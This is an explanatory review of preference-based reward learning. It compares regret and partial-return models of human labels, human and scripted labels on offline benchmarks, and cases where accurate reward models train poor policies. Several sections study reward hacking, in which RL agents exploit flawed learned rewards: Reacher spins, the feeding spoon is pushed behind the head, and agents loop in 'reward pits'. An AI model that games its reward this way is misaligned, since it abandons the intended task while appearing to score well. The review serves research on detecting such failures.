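If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that a method built on partial return works at all. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation. The optimal advantage of an action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of its optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret and partial-return formulas both compare sums of a number attached to each step. Training finds the numbers that best fit the labels, and researchers call those numbers a reward, but if the labels come from regret, they approximate the optimal advantage.

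In the van example, the true rewards are −1 for each ordinary move and 0 for the move onto the coin. The optimal advantages are 0 for each move to the right, −2 for each of the first two moves to the left and −1 for the move onto the coin.

Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward. The highest possible total is zero, and the agent gets it only by choosing a best action at every step. The discount factor also no longer affects which policies are optimal.

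Using the optimal advantage as the reward can also speed up learning. Under the true reward, the van has to reach the destination before it discovers the 50 points, whereas under the optimal advantage it loses 2 points as soon as it makes a wrong turn. This change of reward is potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential. In tests on 100 small tasks, agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 synthetic regret labels than from the true reward.

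This kind of shaping could explain why human labels worked better than the oracle's on Enduro, where people preferred clips in which the car was closing in on another, but not why 1,400 oracle labels worked slightly better than the true reward on the robot tasks, because those labels came from partial return.

Errors in the approximation cause harm, especially errors in the undetermined constant. Suppose the learned numbers are all 1.5 too high. A move to the right earns 1.5 and a move back loses 0.5, so the van gains 1 point every time it goes right and back, and it can do this forever without arriving. If the numbers are too low, every loop loses points and the agent tries to end the episode quickly, which is bad in a task where it should keep going.

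The researchers checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, comparing agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest learned value. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of them, two facts correctly predicted which agent did better: whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total, and whether the best policy ended the episode. Setting the reward to zero after an episode ends, as described earlier, moved the learned values closer to the correct constant but didn't remove all the error.

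The "reward pits" that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari are also loops with a positive total reward. An exact optimal advantage is never above zero at any step, so it can't add up to a positive total over a loop. The pits must therefore have come from fitting errors, or from labellers who favoured progress without penalising the retreat that followed.

### What this means for synthetic labels

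In a standard benchmark, the oracle labels clips by partial return, the sum of reward within each clip, and the reward model is built on the same rule. The benchmark therefore tests the method on labels that satisfy the method's central assumption, which people's labels apparently don't. B-Pref's myopic teacher has the same problem because it also counts only reward inside the clip.

The choice of labeller can also affect which method looks better. Knox and colleagues generated synthetic labels from partial return and from regret on 100 random grids, then fitted both formulas to each set of labels. Each formula did best on labels from its own measure. When the formula and labels didn't match, partial return fitted to regret labels did better than regret fitted to partial-return labels. An oracle benchmark would therefore make a regret-based method look worse than it would with people who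 judge by regret.

A regret-based oracle is harder to build than one that adds up rewards, because calculating regret requires V\*, and nobody knows V\* exactly for a walking robot. Researchers would have to estimate it, for example from an agent already trained on the true reward, and errors in the estimate would cause errors in the labels.

Comparing whole episodes avoids much of the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction to it. It uses labels on whole episodes instead of short segments to reduce the harm from a wrong model of human preferences. The labeller no longer has to guess what happens next, so total reward becomes a more plausible basis for the choice. But each label covers many more steps, so it is harder to work out which steps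 mattered. The experiments use synthetic labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, so they don't show whether people really judge whole episodes by total reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, present a related method that asks for comparisons between imagined episodes instead of videos. They describe each episode by totals, such as the number of critical cases under a pandemic lockdown policy. They too simulate human labels with a known reward.

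### Differences that people don't notice

Regret and partial return both assume that the labeller can see what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

log-odds = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in reward that the person would recognise after careful thought. β measures how much of that difference they notice, and η is a bias towards one option for some other reason, such as its position on the screen. People can split 50 to 50 on a pair because the options are almost equally good (Δ is small), or because an important difference is hard to spot (β is small). The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

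If β varies between pairs, the fitted rewards can rank options wrongly even when most people choose correctly on every pair. Suppose A is best, B second and C worst. People choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C only 52% of the time because A's advantage over C is hard to see. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total share of wins. B's total is 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08 and A's is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04, so the model ranks B first, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct this.

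Low attention also makes labels much less informative. In Xing's analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better is proportional to 1/β², so halving β quadruples that number.

The evidence so far comes from outside robotics. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, Xing found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce. No single reward can represent these cycles. Uneven attention would cause this pattern, but so would mixing votes from people with different tastes. In another dataset, of visual comparisons, response times gave information about how large a difference was, which a single label did not. Recording how long labellers take might therefore help distinguish close pairs from confusing ones.

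When people compare clips, the hardest thing to see is often what will happen after the clip ends. Someone who wants to judge by regret may not notice that a robot is about to lose its balance, and their label will then look like a judgement of partial return. B-Pref's Stoc and Mistake teachers don't reproduce this pattern, because neither is most likely to err when a large difference is hard to see.

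### Training people to fit the formula

Researchers can also try to change how people label, rather than changing the formula to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and their co-workers tested this in the delivery game. In one experiment, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two measures, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and then collected 50 labels from each person. They also repeated the training but collected the labels in a new spaceship game with different rewards. In the last experiment, they changed only the question. In place of the usual "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

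The table shows how many labels matched each measure, first in an untreated group and then in a group the researchers steered towards that measure.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Measure shown on screen | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Different question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

People learned to judge by partial return more readily than by regret, and they kept doing so in a new game, where regret training had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect mental fatigue, since people in the regret group found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Regret training also had less room to improve people's judgments, because untrained people already matched regret fairly well. People in the new game rated, from 1 to 7, how often they agreed with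 the rule they had learned, and the averages were 6.6 for regret and 4.8 for partial return.

A closer match between the labels and a formula didn't always produce a better reward. In the original game, labels from people trained on partial return led to comparatively poor policies when the team used the partial-return formula to learn a reward from them. The team thinks this happened because the formula leaves the reward ambiguous. In the new game, both kinds of training improved the learned rewards, even though regret training hadn't changed how closely the labels matched regret.

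The training and question experiments had nine or ten people in each group, compared with 39 to 43 in the on-screen experiment. Participants in every experiment knew the exact rewards. Someone labelling clips to teach a robot to do a backflip doesn't, so they can't calculate a score for each clip. Changing the question is the easiest method to use there, and the ten-point shift towards partial return suggests that the wording should be chosen as carefully as the formula.

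### The case for keeping partial return

Partial return takes much less computation to use than regret. Fitting a reward with the regret formula requires finding the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, and the candidate changes at every update. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the game again each time by estimating values from a stored set of 70 policies. Even with only six adjustable numbers in their reward, training was slower and the loss was unstable. They expect methods from related fields to make larger problems manageable. Contrastive preference learning also starts from regret, but it learns a policy directly and so avoids calculating values for a changing reward.

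The regret formula also assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a novice watching an unfamiliar robot. Judging by partial return takes less knowledge, and assuming that labellers do so often gives acceptable results even when they actually judge by regret. In fine-tuning language models, where each reply usually counts as a single step, the standard method follows from either measure, so the choice changes only the interpretation.

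Longer clips may also narrow the gap. Knox and colleagues found that the two formulas performed about equally well with 20-step clips and error-free synthetic labels, when each formula was used with labels from its own measure. But 20 steps cover a large part of a small grid, while a 50-step clip covers only a twentieth of a 1,000-step robot episode and leaves out far more of what happens later.

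Partial return is therefore a reasonable default for fitting a reward when every episode has the same length, because an error in the constant then does no harm. It is riskier if the agent can choose when an episode ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences* warns that the method often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against ending an episode, even with the correction for end states. Other researchers still sum the rewards but let each step's reward depend on what happened earlier in the clip.

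## Fixed datasets labelled by people and by scripts

In the crowd study of the simulated walker, agents trained on human labels soon behaved differently from those trained on synthetic labels, so the two kinds of labels no longer covered the same clips. In offline learning, the agent learns only from recorded behaviour, so people and a script can label exactly the same pairs. But on some recordings an agent does well whatever its reward is, so a high score there is weak evidence of good labels.

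### Learning from recordings

An offline experiment starts with a large recording of states and actions, often a million steps long, with the rewards removed. A labeller compares a few hundred pairs of segments cut from it. A reward model fitted to these labels then assigns a reward to every step in the recording, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled recording. The agent doesn't act in the environment until researchers test it.

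Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to fail on fixed datasets because it may overestimate the value of an unrecorded action, and the agent can't try that action to correct the estimate. Offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic about anything outside the dataset. Of the three that recur below, CQL lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, IQL avoids estimating their value, and TD3BC also trains the agent to copy the recorded actions.

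Most of this work uses D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour. Its "medium-replay" datasets contain everything a partly trained agent experienced while learning, and its "medium-expert" datasets contain equal parts partly trained and expert behaviour. Scores are measured with the true reward and scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

### How Preference Transformer weights a clip

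The standard reward model assumes that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every step in a clip counts equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both assumptions. They keep the logistic formula but replace each clip's sum of rewards with a weighted sum:

W = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t. This lets the model represent tasks such as a double backflip, where the reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned. A simulated hopper learned to do this from 300 human labels, while an agent with a standard reward model failed.

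The weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, including later steps. For each step, the network computes a relevance score for every step in the clip and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The weight of a step is the average share that step receives, so the weights also add up to 1.

Suppose a robot does well for three steps and falls on the fourth, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −2. Equal weights of 0.25 give the clip a score of 0.25, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers it to a clip scoring 0 is about 56%. If the fall has a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the score is −1.1 and the probability drops to 25%.

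The weights also affect how much a label changes each reward. The slope of the loss for step t is now wₜ(P − μ), so the fall receives seven times the correction of any other step. In two maze recordings that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The agent trains on rₜ alone, so the weights help only by assigning credit while the model is fitted.

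### Human and script labels for the same datasets

Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves, then repeated the training with labels from a script, the oracle labeller of earlier sections. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The locomotion tasks use the hopper and the walker, and the arm tasks involve lifting a cube or moving a can. They also tested an LSTM, an older type of network that carries information forward from earlier steps but weights them all equally. Each figure averages four datasets, with eight runs each, and the arm scores are success rates.

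| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| | script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | |
| Locomotion | human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| | script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | |
| Arm | human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| | script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | |

The standard model did worse with human labels than with script labels in all three groups, while Preference Transformer's averages changed by less than 4 points. On locomotion, the LSTM came first with script labels, but Preference Transformer came first with human labels.

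But this reversal depends on one dataset, hopper-medium-expert, where Preference Transformer averaged 39 with script labels. Results on that dataset varied widely even with the true reward, with a standard deviation of 41. When that dataset is excluded, Preference Transformer beats the LSTM with both kinds of labels.

Most of the standard model's loss on locomotion comes from hopper-medium-replay, where it scored 62.8 with script labels and 11.6 with human labels, against 83.1 with the true reward. The human-label scores had a standard deviation of 30. The model probably failed completely in most runs and worked well in one, since one score of about 90 and seven close to 0 would produce this mean and standard deviation.

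The AntMaze averages also combine large differences in opposite directions. On one large-maze dataset, Preference Transformer scored 42 with human labels and 23 with script labels. On the other, it scored 20 with human labels and 45 with script labels.

### Where people and the script disagreed

Kim and colleagues also measured how often the two labellers chose the same clip, and describe the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In a maze example, only the person considered the robot's direction of travel. In another, the script chose the robot closer to the goal even though that robot had flipped over. In a third, the script didn't account for a walker falling, which a labeller judging by regret would take into account.

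Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on synthetic labels can mislead. Their examples show that this script labelled comparisons poorly, but a better script might have agreed with people more often. The human labellers for AntMaze had written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer, and a program could apply the same rule.

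It is also unclear exactly what the maze script measured. The paper describes a task reward that is zero except near the goal, so most pairs of clips should tie on that reward. A script that picks the clip where the robot is closer to the goal must use some measure of distance.

Scores based on the true reward could favour the script, so Kim and colleagues also compared the finished AntMaze agents by eye, without knowing which reward had trained which agent. They preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer. The crowd study lacked this useful check, although the judges were the same researchers who had written the rules and labelled the clips.

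### The same reward model with another algorithm

An, Lee and colleagues (2023) reused many of these human labels in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* to test DPPO, a method that doesn't learn a reward. A network learns to predict which of two clips the labeller would choose, and its predictions serve as labels for more pairs from the recording. DPPO then trains the policy to act more like the preferred clip than the rejected one. It measures how closely the policy matches a clip by averaging the difference between the policy's action and the recorded action across all steps.

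With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six locomotion datasets. Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 when IQL trained the policy and 62.2 when CQL did. With script labels, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as they had with human labels, but the CQL version did significantly worse. An and colleagues take this as confirmation that human and script labels aren't interchangeable.

The two Preference Transformer versions differed only in the offline algorithm, so an experiment with IQL alone would not have shown the effect. But the three methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of label, so a developer using script labels to choose between them would still have picked the one that worked best with human labels.

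The study also shows how much results vary between research groups. An and colleagues scored 59.7 on hopper-medium-replay using Preference Transformer with IQL and the published human labels, where Kim and colleagues had scored 84.5. This 25-point gap is larger than most of the differences between human and script labels.

An and colleagues left out AntMaze because of a bug. The recordings are meant for a goal that moves from episode to episode, but the test environment always uses the same goal. When they corrected this, IQL's average with the true reward fell from about 61 to 7. The true-reward score of 58.8 in the earlier table is therefore a questionable baseline for judging the learned rewards.

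### Crowd labels on many tasks

*Uni-RLHF* compares script labels with labels from about 100 crowd workers who had no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The researchers labelled five examples to show the workers, checked the workers' labels against a small set of expert labels, and discarded the work of anyone who fell below an accuracy threshold. On one driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The filter removes careless work, but it also removes people who judge by a different standard, so the remaining labels reflect the judgement of trained labellers more than that of the public.

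The table shows average scores on nine locomotion datasets, with three runs each. The transformer reward model follows the design of Kim and colleagues.

| Algorithm | True reward | Standard model, script | Standard model, crowd | Transformer, script | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

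With IQL, scores were almost the same whether people or scripts labelled the clips. With TD3BC, switching from script labels to crowd labels lowered the standard model's score by 23 points and raised the transformer's by 8. A developer using TD3BC and script labels would have chosen the standard model, which was clearly worse than the transformer with crowd labels.

These results also contradict those of Kim and colleagues. On hopper-medium-replay with IQL and crowd labels, the standard model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7, whereas Kim and colleagues reported 11.6 and 84.5. On AntMaze, the standard model averaged 55.9 with crowd labels, compared with their 20.2. The labellers, code and number of runs all differed, so the cause is unclear. But human labels evidently don't always make the standard model fail.

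On three driving tasks, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for script labels and 70% for the hand-written reward. The advantage came mostly from left turns, where the rates were 70% for crowd labels, 52% for script labels and 53% for the hand-written reward. The hand-written reward combined eight factors, and people may judge this kind of task as a whole better than a formula does. Crowd labels also led on all five Atari games, but on Boxing, Enduro and Pong the lead was well within the variation between runs.

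### Rewards that carry no information

A good score normally suggests that the learned reward was useful. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by replacing every reward in a recording with zero or with the recording's average reward. They trained agents on these uninformative rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true reward. The scores below are raw returns, averaged over three runs.

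| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper-expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 | 5% |

The last column measures how much an agent loses without an informative reward:

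degradation = (true − best baseline) / (true − worst baseline)

The baselines are the average reward, the zero reward and a policy that acts at random. If the best baseline outperforms the true reward, the degradation counts as zero. For Maze2D-medium, where a ball must roll to a target, the degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 86%. Only five of 17 datasets reached the 20% degradation that Shin and colleagues required: two mazes, a traffic-merging task, a kitchen task and a set of random halfcheetah movements.

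Their main algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, shows why a zero reward can work. It copies each recorded action with a weight of

exp((R − V) / β)

R is the return that followed the action, V is the expected return from that state, and β sets how strongly the algorithm favours better actions. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1. The algorithm then copies the recorded actions, which is enough if an expert produced them.

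A constant positive reward can do even better when recordings differ in length. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, a recording in which the hopper falls after 100 steps has a return of 63, and one that lasts 1,000 steps has a return of 100. At β = 20, the longer recording gets about six times the weight at the start. The agent learns to stay upright because the recording stops when the hopper falls.

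A low degradation score can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true reward. On halfcheetah with the true reward, the agent trained on expert recordings scored only 468, compared with 4,096 for the one trained on mediocre recordings. When performance on the expert data is this poor, a low degradation score isn't evidence that the reward doesn't matter there.

### Why pessimism can replace a reward

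Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They replaced each true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. Many agents still performed well, and some beat agents trained on the true reward.

Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in the recordings. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to anything it has no data on. If recordings of a hopper stop when it falls, the algorithm has no data on what follows, so it learns to avoid falling under almost any reward. In the hopper-medium recordings, the score is nearly proportional to how long the robot stays up, so an agent that avoids falling scores well.

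They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, among policies that stay within the recorded states and actions. If all of those policies are good, a wrong reward does no harm.

The result depends partly on how researchers treat the end of an episode. For the wrong-reward tests, Li, Misra and colleagues removed the final transition from hopper and walker recordings, so a fall looked like missing data. If they had instead marked the fall as an ending with no further reward, the reversed reward could have favoured falling, because a fall would have stopped the penalties.

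To measure the bias of a dataset, they compare the best achievable return with the lowest return obtained under the three wrong rewards:

estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest return)

If the best return is 100, the estimate is 5 when the worst of the three agents reaches 80, and 1.1 when that agent reaches only 10. They recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine control in offline studies.

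### Which datasets can test label quality

A high score on a strongly biased dataset is weak evidence of good labels. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on walker2d-medium-expert, all three reward models scored between 108 and 111 with both kinds of labels. Longer recordings in this dataset tend to have higher returns, so the labels may have contributed very little. Scores that stay near zero even with the true reward are no more informative, and IQL had such scores on four of the nine robot-hand datasets in the Uni-RLHF experiments.

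A low score is more informative than a high one, provided the same algorithm succeeds with the true reward. The standard model scored only 11.6 on hopper-medium-replay, so its learned reward was flawed, regardless of any bias in the recordings.

The medium-replay recordings of the hopper and walker are better tests because they contain varied behaviour, and staying upright isn't enough for a high score. Li, Misra and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did worse there than the true reward. Shin and colleagues found no loss on hopper-medium-replay, probably because their algorithm was weaker. The studies by Kim and colleagues and Uni-RLHF contradict each other on that dataset.

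Halfcheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information about how good the behaviour is. The medium-expert set contains both poor and excellent behaviour, and scores fell as the wrong rewards moved further from the true one. In the Uni-RLHF experiments with IQL, both reward models scored 91 to 93 on this dataset with either kind of label, compared with 94.7 for the true reward. This is fairly good evidence that the agent could learn which behaviour to follow from either crowd or script labels.

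Six people labelled Maze2D-medium clips for Shin and colleagues, and the best method trained on their labels scored 122.6, far above the 30 to 45 of the uninformative baselines. The same method had scored about 122 with oracle labels. Human and synthetic labels therefore worked about equally well on a dataset where the reward clearly mattered, though the task was simple and the study small.

The controls also help interpret tests of new methods. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave every step of a preferred clip a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected clip −1, without fitting a reward model. If no state-action pair appears twice, these extreme values minimise the prediction loss. In many of the paper's D4RL-based tests, the resulting agents performed about as well as agents trained on true rewards. These crude rewards might contain enough information, or learning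 from these recordings might require very little reward information. Training the same algorithms on constant rewards would help tell these explanations apart.

### Offline studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use the 2023 labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) takes human labels from Kim and colleagues and flips 10%, 20% or 40% of those that aren't ties. Like B-Pref's Mistake teacher, this adds only random errors. The paper also scores learned rewards by their correlation with the true reward. Human and scripted labels often differed on these tasks, so a reward model that closely matched the human labels could score badly on this measure.

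*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* first trains an agent on recordings without rewards, then uses preference labels to select and refine its behaviour. On two walker tasks, the same pre-trained agent earned much lower returns with a reward fitted to preferences than with the true reward. The results therefore depended on more than the recordings, so these tasks can reveal differences between rewards.

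*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reuses pairs chosen by Kim and colleagues but replaces the human labels with script labels on every dataset except hopper-medium-replay. An average over its locomotion tasks therefore mixes two kinds of labels, and the human ones are all on the dataset where the choice of labeller mattered most in 2023. Human labels already exist for the other hopper and walker datasets, so testing the method with both kinds would require no new labelling.

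## Accurate reward models that train poor policies

A reward model can predict almost every label correctly and still train an agent that fails at its task. This can happen even when a program supplies error-free labels, so more accurate labels alone won't prevent it. Test labels measure the reward model's accuracy on recorded behaviour, but an agent in training searches for whatever earns the most predicted reward, including behaviour not in the recordings.

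### Three tasks with correct labels

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this failure on three simulated robot tasks. In the first, Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the second, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, it scratches an itch on a person's arm.

The team trained an expert agent on the true reward and recorded it with varying amounts of noise in its actions, from none to completely random. An oracle then compared every pair among 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 labels. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to determine the true reward. New agents were trained on the finished reward model for one million steps, with three seeds per task.

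| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The test accuracy comes from 1,770 pairs among 60 new recordings made the same way as the training data. Many of these pairs were probably easy. If the six noise levels were equally common, about five pairs in six compared recordings with different amounts of noise, and more noise usually means a lower return. A reward model could get most of those right just by detecting how randomly the robot moved. The many training labels also covered relatively little behaviour, because each recording appeared in 323 pairs.

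The success rate on feeding rose from 0.06 with 780 labels to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with the full set, but on itch scratching it never got above 0.01. On Reacher, going from 7,140 labels to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the agent's true return fell from −12 to −43.

### The wrong kind of distance

The feeding robot's reward model learned a signed distance, but the true reward uses an absolute distance. Suppose x is the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the person's head, with negative values in front of the mouth and positive values behind it. Without its terms for food and force, the true reward is −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. The reward model learned something closer to x.

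| Spoon position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards are identical for every position in front of the mouth, and in nearly all the recordings the spoon approached from there. The labels therefore did little to determine which of the two the reward model learned. An agent that maximises the learned reward pushes the spoon behind the person's head. The spoon passes the mouth on the way, which may be why the agent still succeeded 60% of the time.

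In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. In the recordings, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. The weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the agent could get a large predicted reward by spinning much faster than anything in the data. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test recordings.

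### Ruling out a failure of the optimiser

An agent can perform poorly because its learned reward is wrong or because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to maximise a good reward. To tell which, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two agents, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. If the agent trained on the true reward scores higher, the algorithm missed a better solution. If the agent trained on the learned reward scores higher, the algorithm found behaviour that earns more learned reward than competent performance does, so the learned reward is at fault.

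On all three tasks, the failed agent had a higher average predicted return than the successful one. The averages were 277 and 124 on feeding, 45 and 3 on Reacher, and 17 and 10 on itch scratching.

The same check gave the opposite result on HalfCheetah, the running robot from earlier sections. With 52,326 labels, the agent trained on the learned reward had a predicted return of 191, while the agent trained on the true reward had 816, so the optimiser had failed. With only 780 labels, the predicted returns were 1,608 and 1,101, so the reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's true reward was easier to learn from many labels because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as a single input.

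### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and hidden food

The team then varied the reward model's inputs and who labelled the data. In Reacher, eight of the 13 inputs, including the joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Removing them improved the agent drastically, and performance worsened almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. A designer who doesn't know the true reward may not know which inputs to remove.

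In the itch-scratching task, the reward model had all the measurements it needed to recognise a scratch, but it had to combine contact, movement since the last contact and a limit on force. A larger network and more labels did not solve the problem, but adding one input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance.

Tien and colleagues tested label noise with simulated teachers like those in B-Pref. Agents did much worse with these teachers than with the oracle, although the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. The Stoc teacher, which errs mostly on close pairs, got only about 3% of labels wrong. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out labels trained worse agents than others with 98.5%.

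Even the Skip teacher did harm, although it leaves out only pairs in which both recordings have low reward, and had seemed to help on B-Pref's four-legged robot. The results may differ because B-Pref raises the threshold as the agent improves and continues labelling throughout training. With a fixed set of recordings, skipping permanently removes information about which kinds of failure are worse, and a new agent needs that information because it starts out failing.

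The last test hid the food from the reward model, although the labels still depended on it. The agent learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 0.04, compared with 0.97 when the reward model could see the food. The 0.97 is much higher than the 0.60 in the main experiment, so the two experiments evidently used different settings. An agent trained on the true reward had a success rate of 0.99 even though it could not observe the food. The agent in the test therefore failed because the reward model lacked the information it needed to learn the right reward.

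Human labels are especially prone to this problem because a person watching a video can respond to spilled food, a scratched table or an awkward movement that the robot's sensors don't record. Standard benchmarks rarely test for this because their oracles usually calculate labels from the same state that the reward model receives.

### Close on the labelled data, far away elsewhere

Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one avoids the need to train an agent at all. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure for this called EPIC distance. It first removes any difference due to potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next, and converts it into a distance:

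D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and exactly opposed rewards have a distance of 1. The distance depends on which transitions the researcher chooses. Tien and colleagues measured it once on the labelled recordings and once on the behaviour that agents produced during training.

| Reward model | Labelled recordings | Agents' behaviour |
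|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Oracle labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Stoc labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network fitted the recordings slightly better than the smaller one, but its rewards did not correlate with the true reward on the agents' behaviour. The agents had moved into states unlike those in the recordings, where the reward model's outputs were unreliable. This change in the data, called distribution shift, happens because an agent is trained to maximise the reward model's output. If the model overvalues an unfamiliar state, training steers the agent towards it.

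Label noise shows the same reversal, but the distances are small. The distances of 0.130 and 0.164 on the agents' behaviour correspond to correlations of about 0.97 and 0.95, which hardly explain a large drop in performance. But a correlation averages over many states, and an agent can seek out the few where the rewards disagree most. With hidden food, the learned reward was already far from the true one on the recordings, so comparing the two directly would have revealed the problem before any agent trained on it. That comparison requires the true reward, which is available only in experiments like these.

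### Better agents, worse rewards

An agent's success is weak evidence about the reward model it trained alongside, as the frozen rewards in Atari showed. In a simple example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three states A > B > C, but the reward model learns A > C > B. An agent trained on this model goes to A and appears to have learned the right goal. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user ranked last.

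McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that training the first agent for longer can make this problem worse. They trained HalfCheetah agents alongside a reward model, using 2,000 synthetic labels on 50-step segments. They varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps without changing the number of labels. For each training length, they trained ten first agents, froze each one's reward model, and trained five new agents on it from scratch.

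A larger training budget gave the first agent a higher true return, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model got lower true returns. A researcher who looked only at the first agent's return would have concluded that training for 8 million steps produced the best reward model, but that model was the worst for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is coverage, the range of behaviour in the labelled data. Each run had 50 rounds of labelling. In a run of 1 million steps, the agent trained for 20,000 steps between rounds, so the clips showed every stage from flailing to running. In a run of 8 million, it trained for 160,000 steps between rounds and soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good runs. The resulting reward model was therefore trained on few examples of the change from poor to good running. A new agent begins with random movements,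 and that reward model had little information about them.

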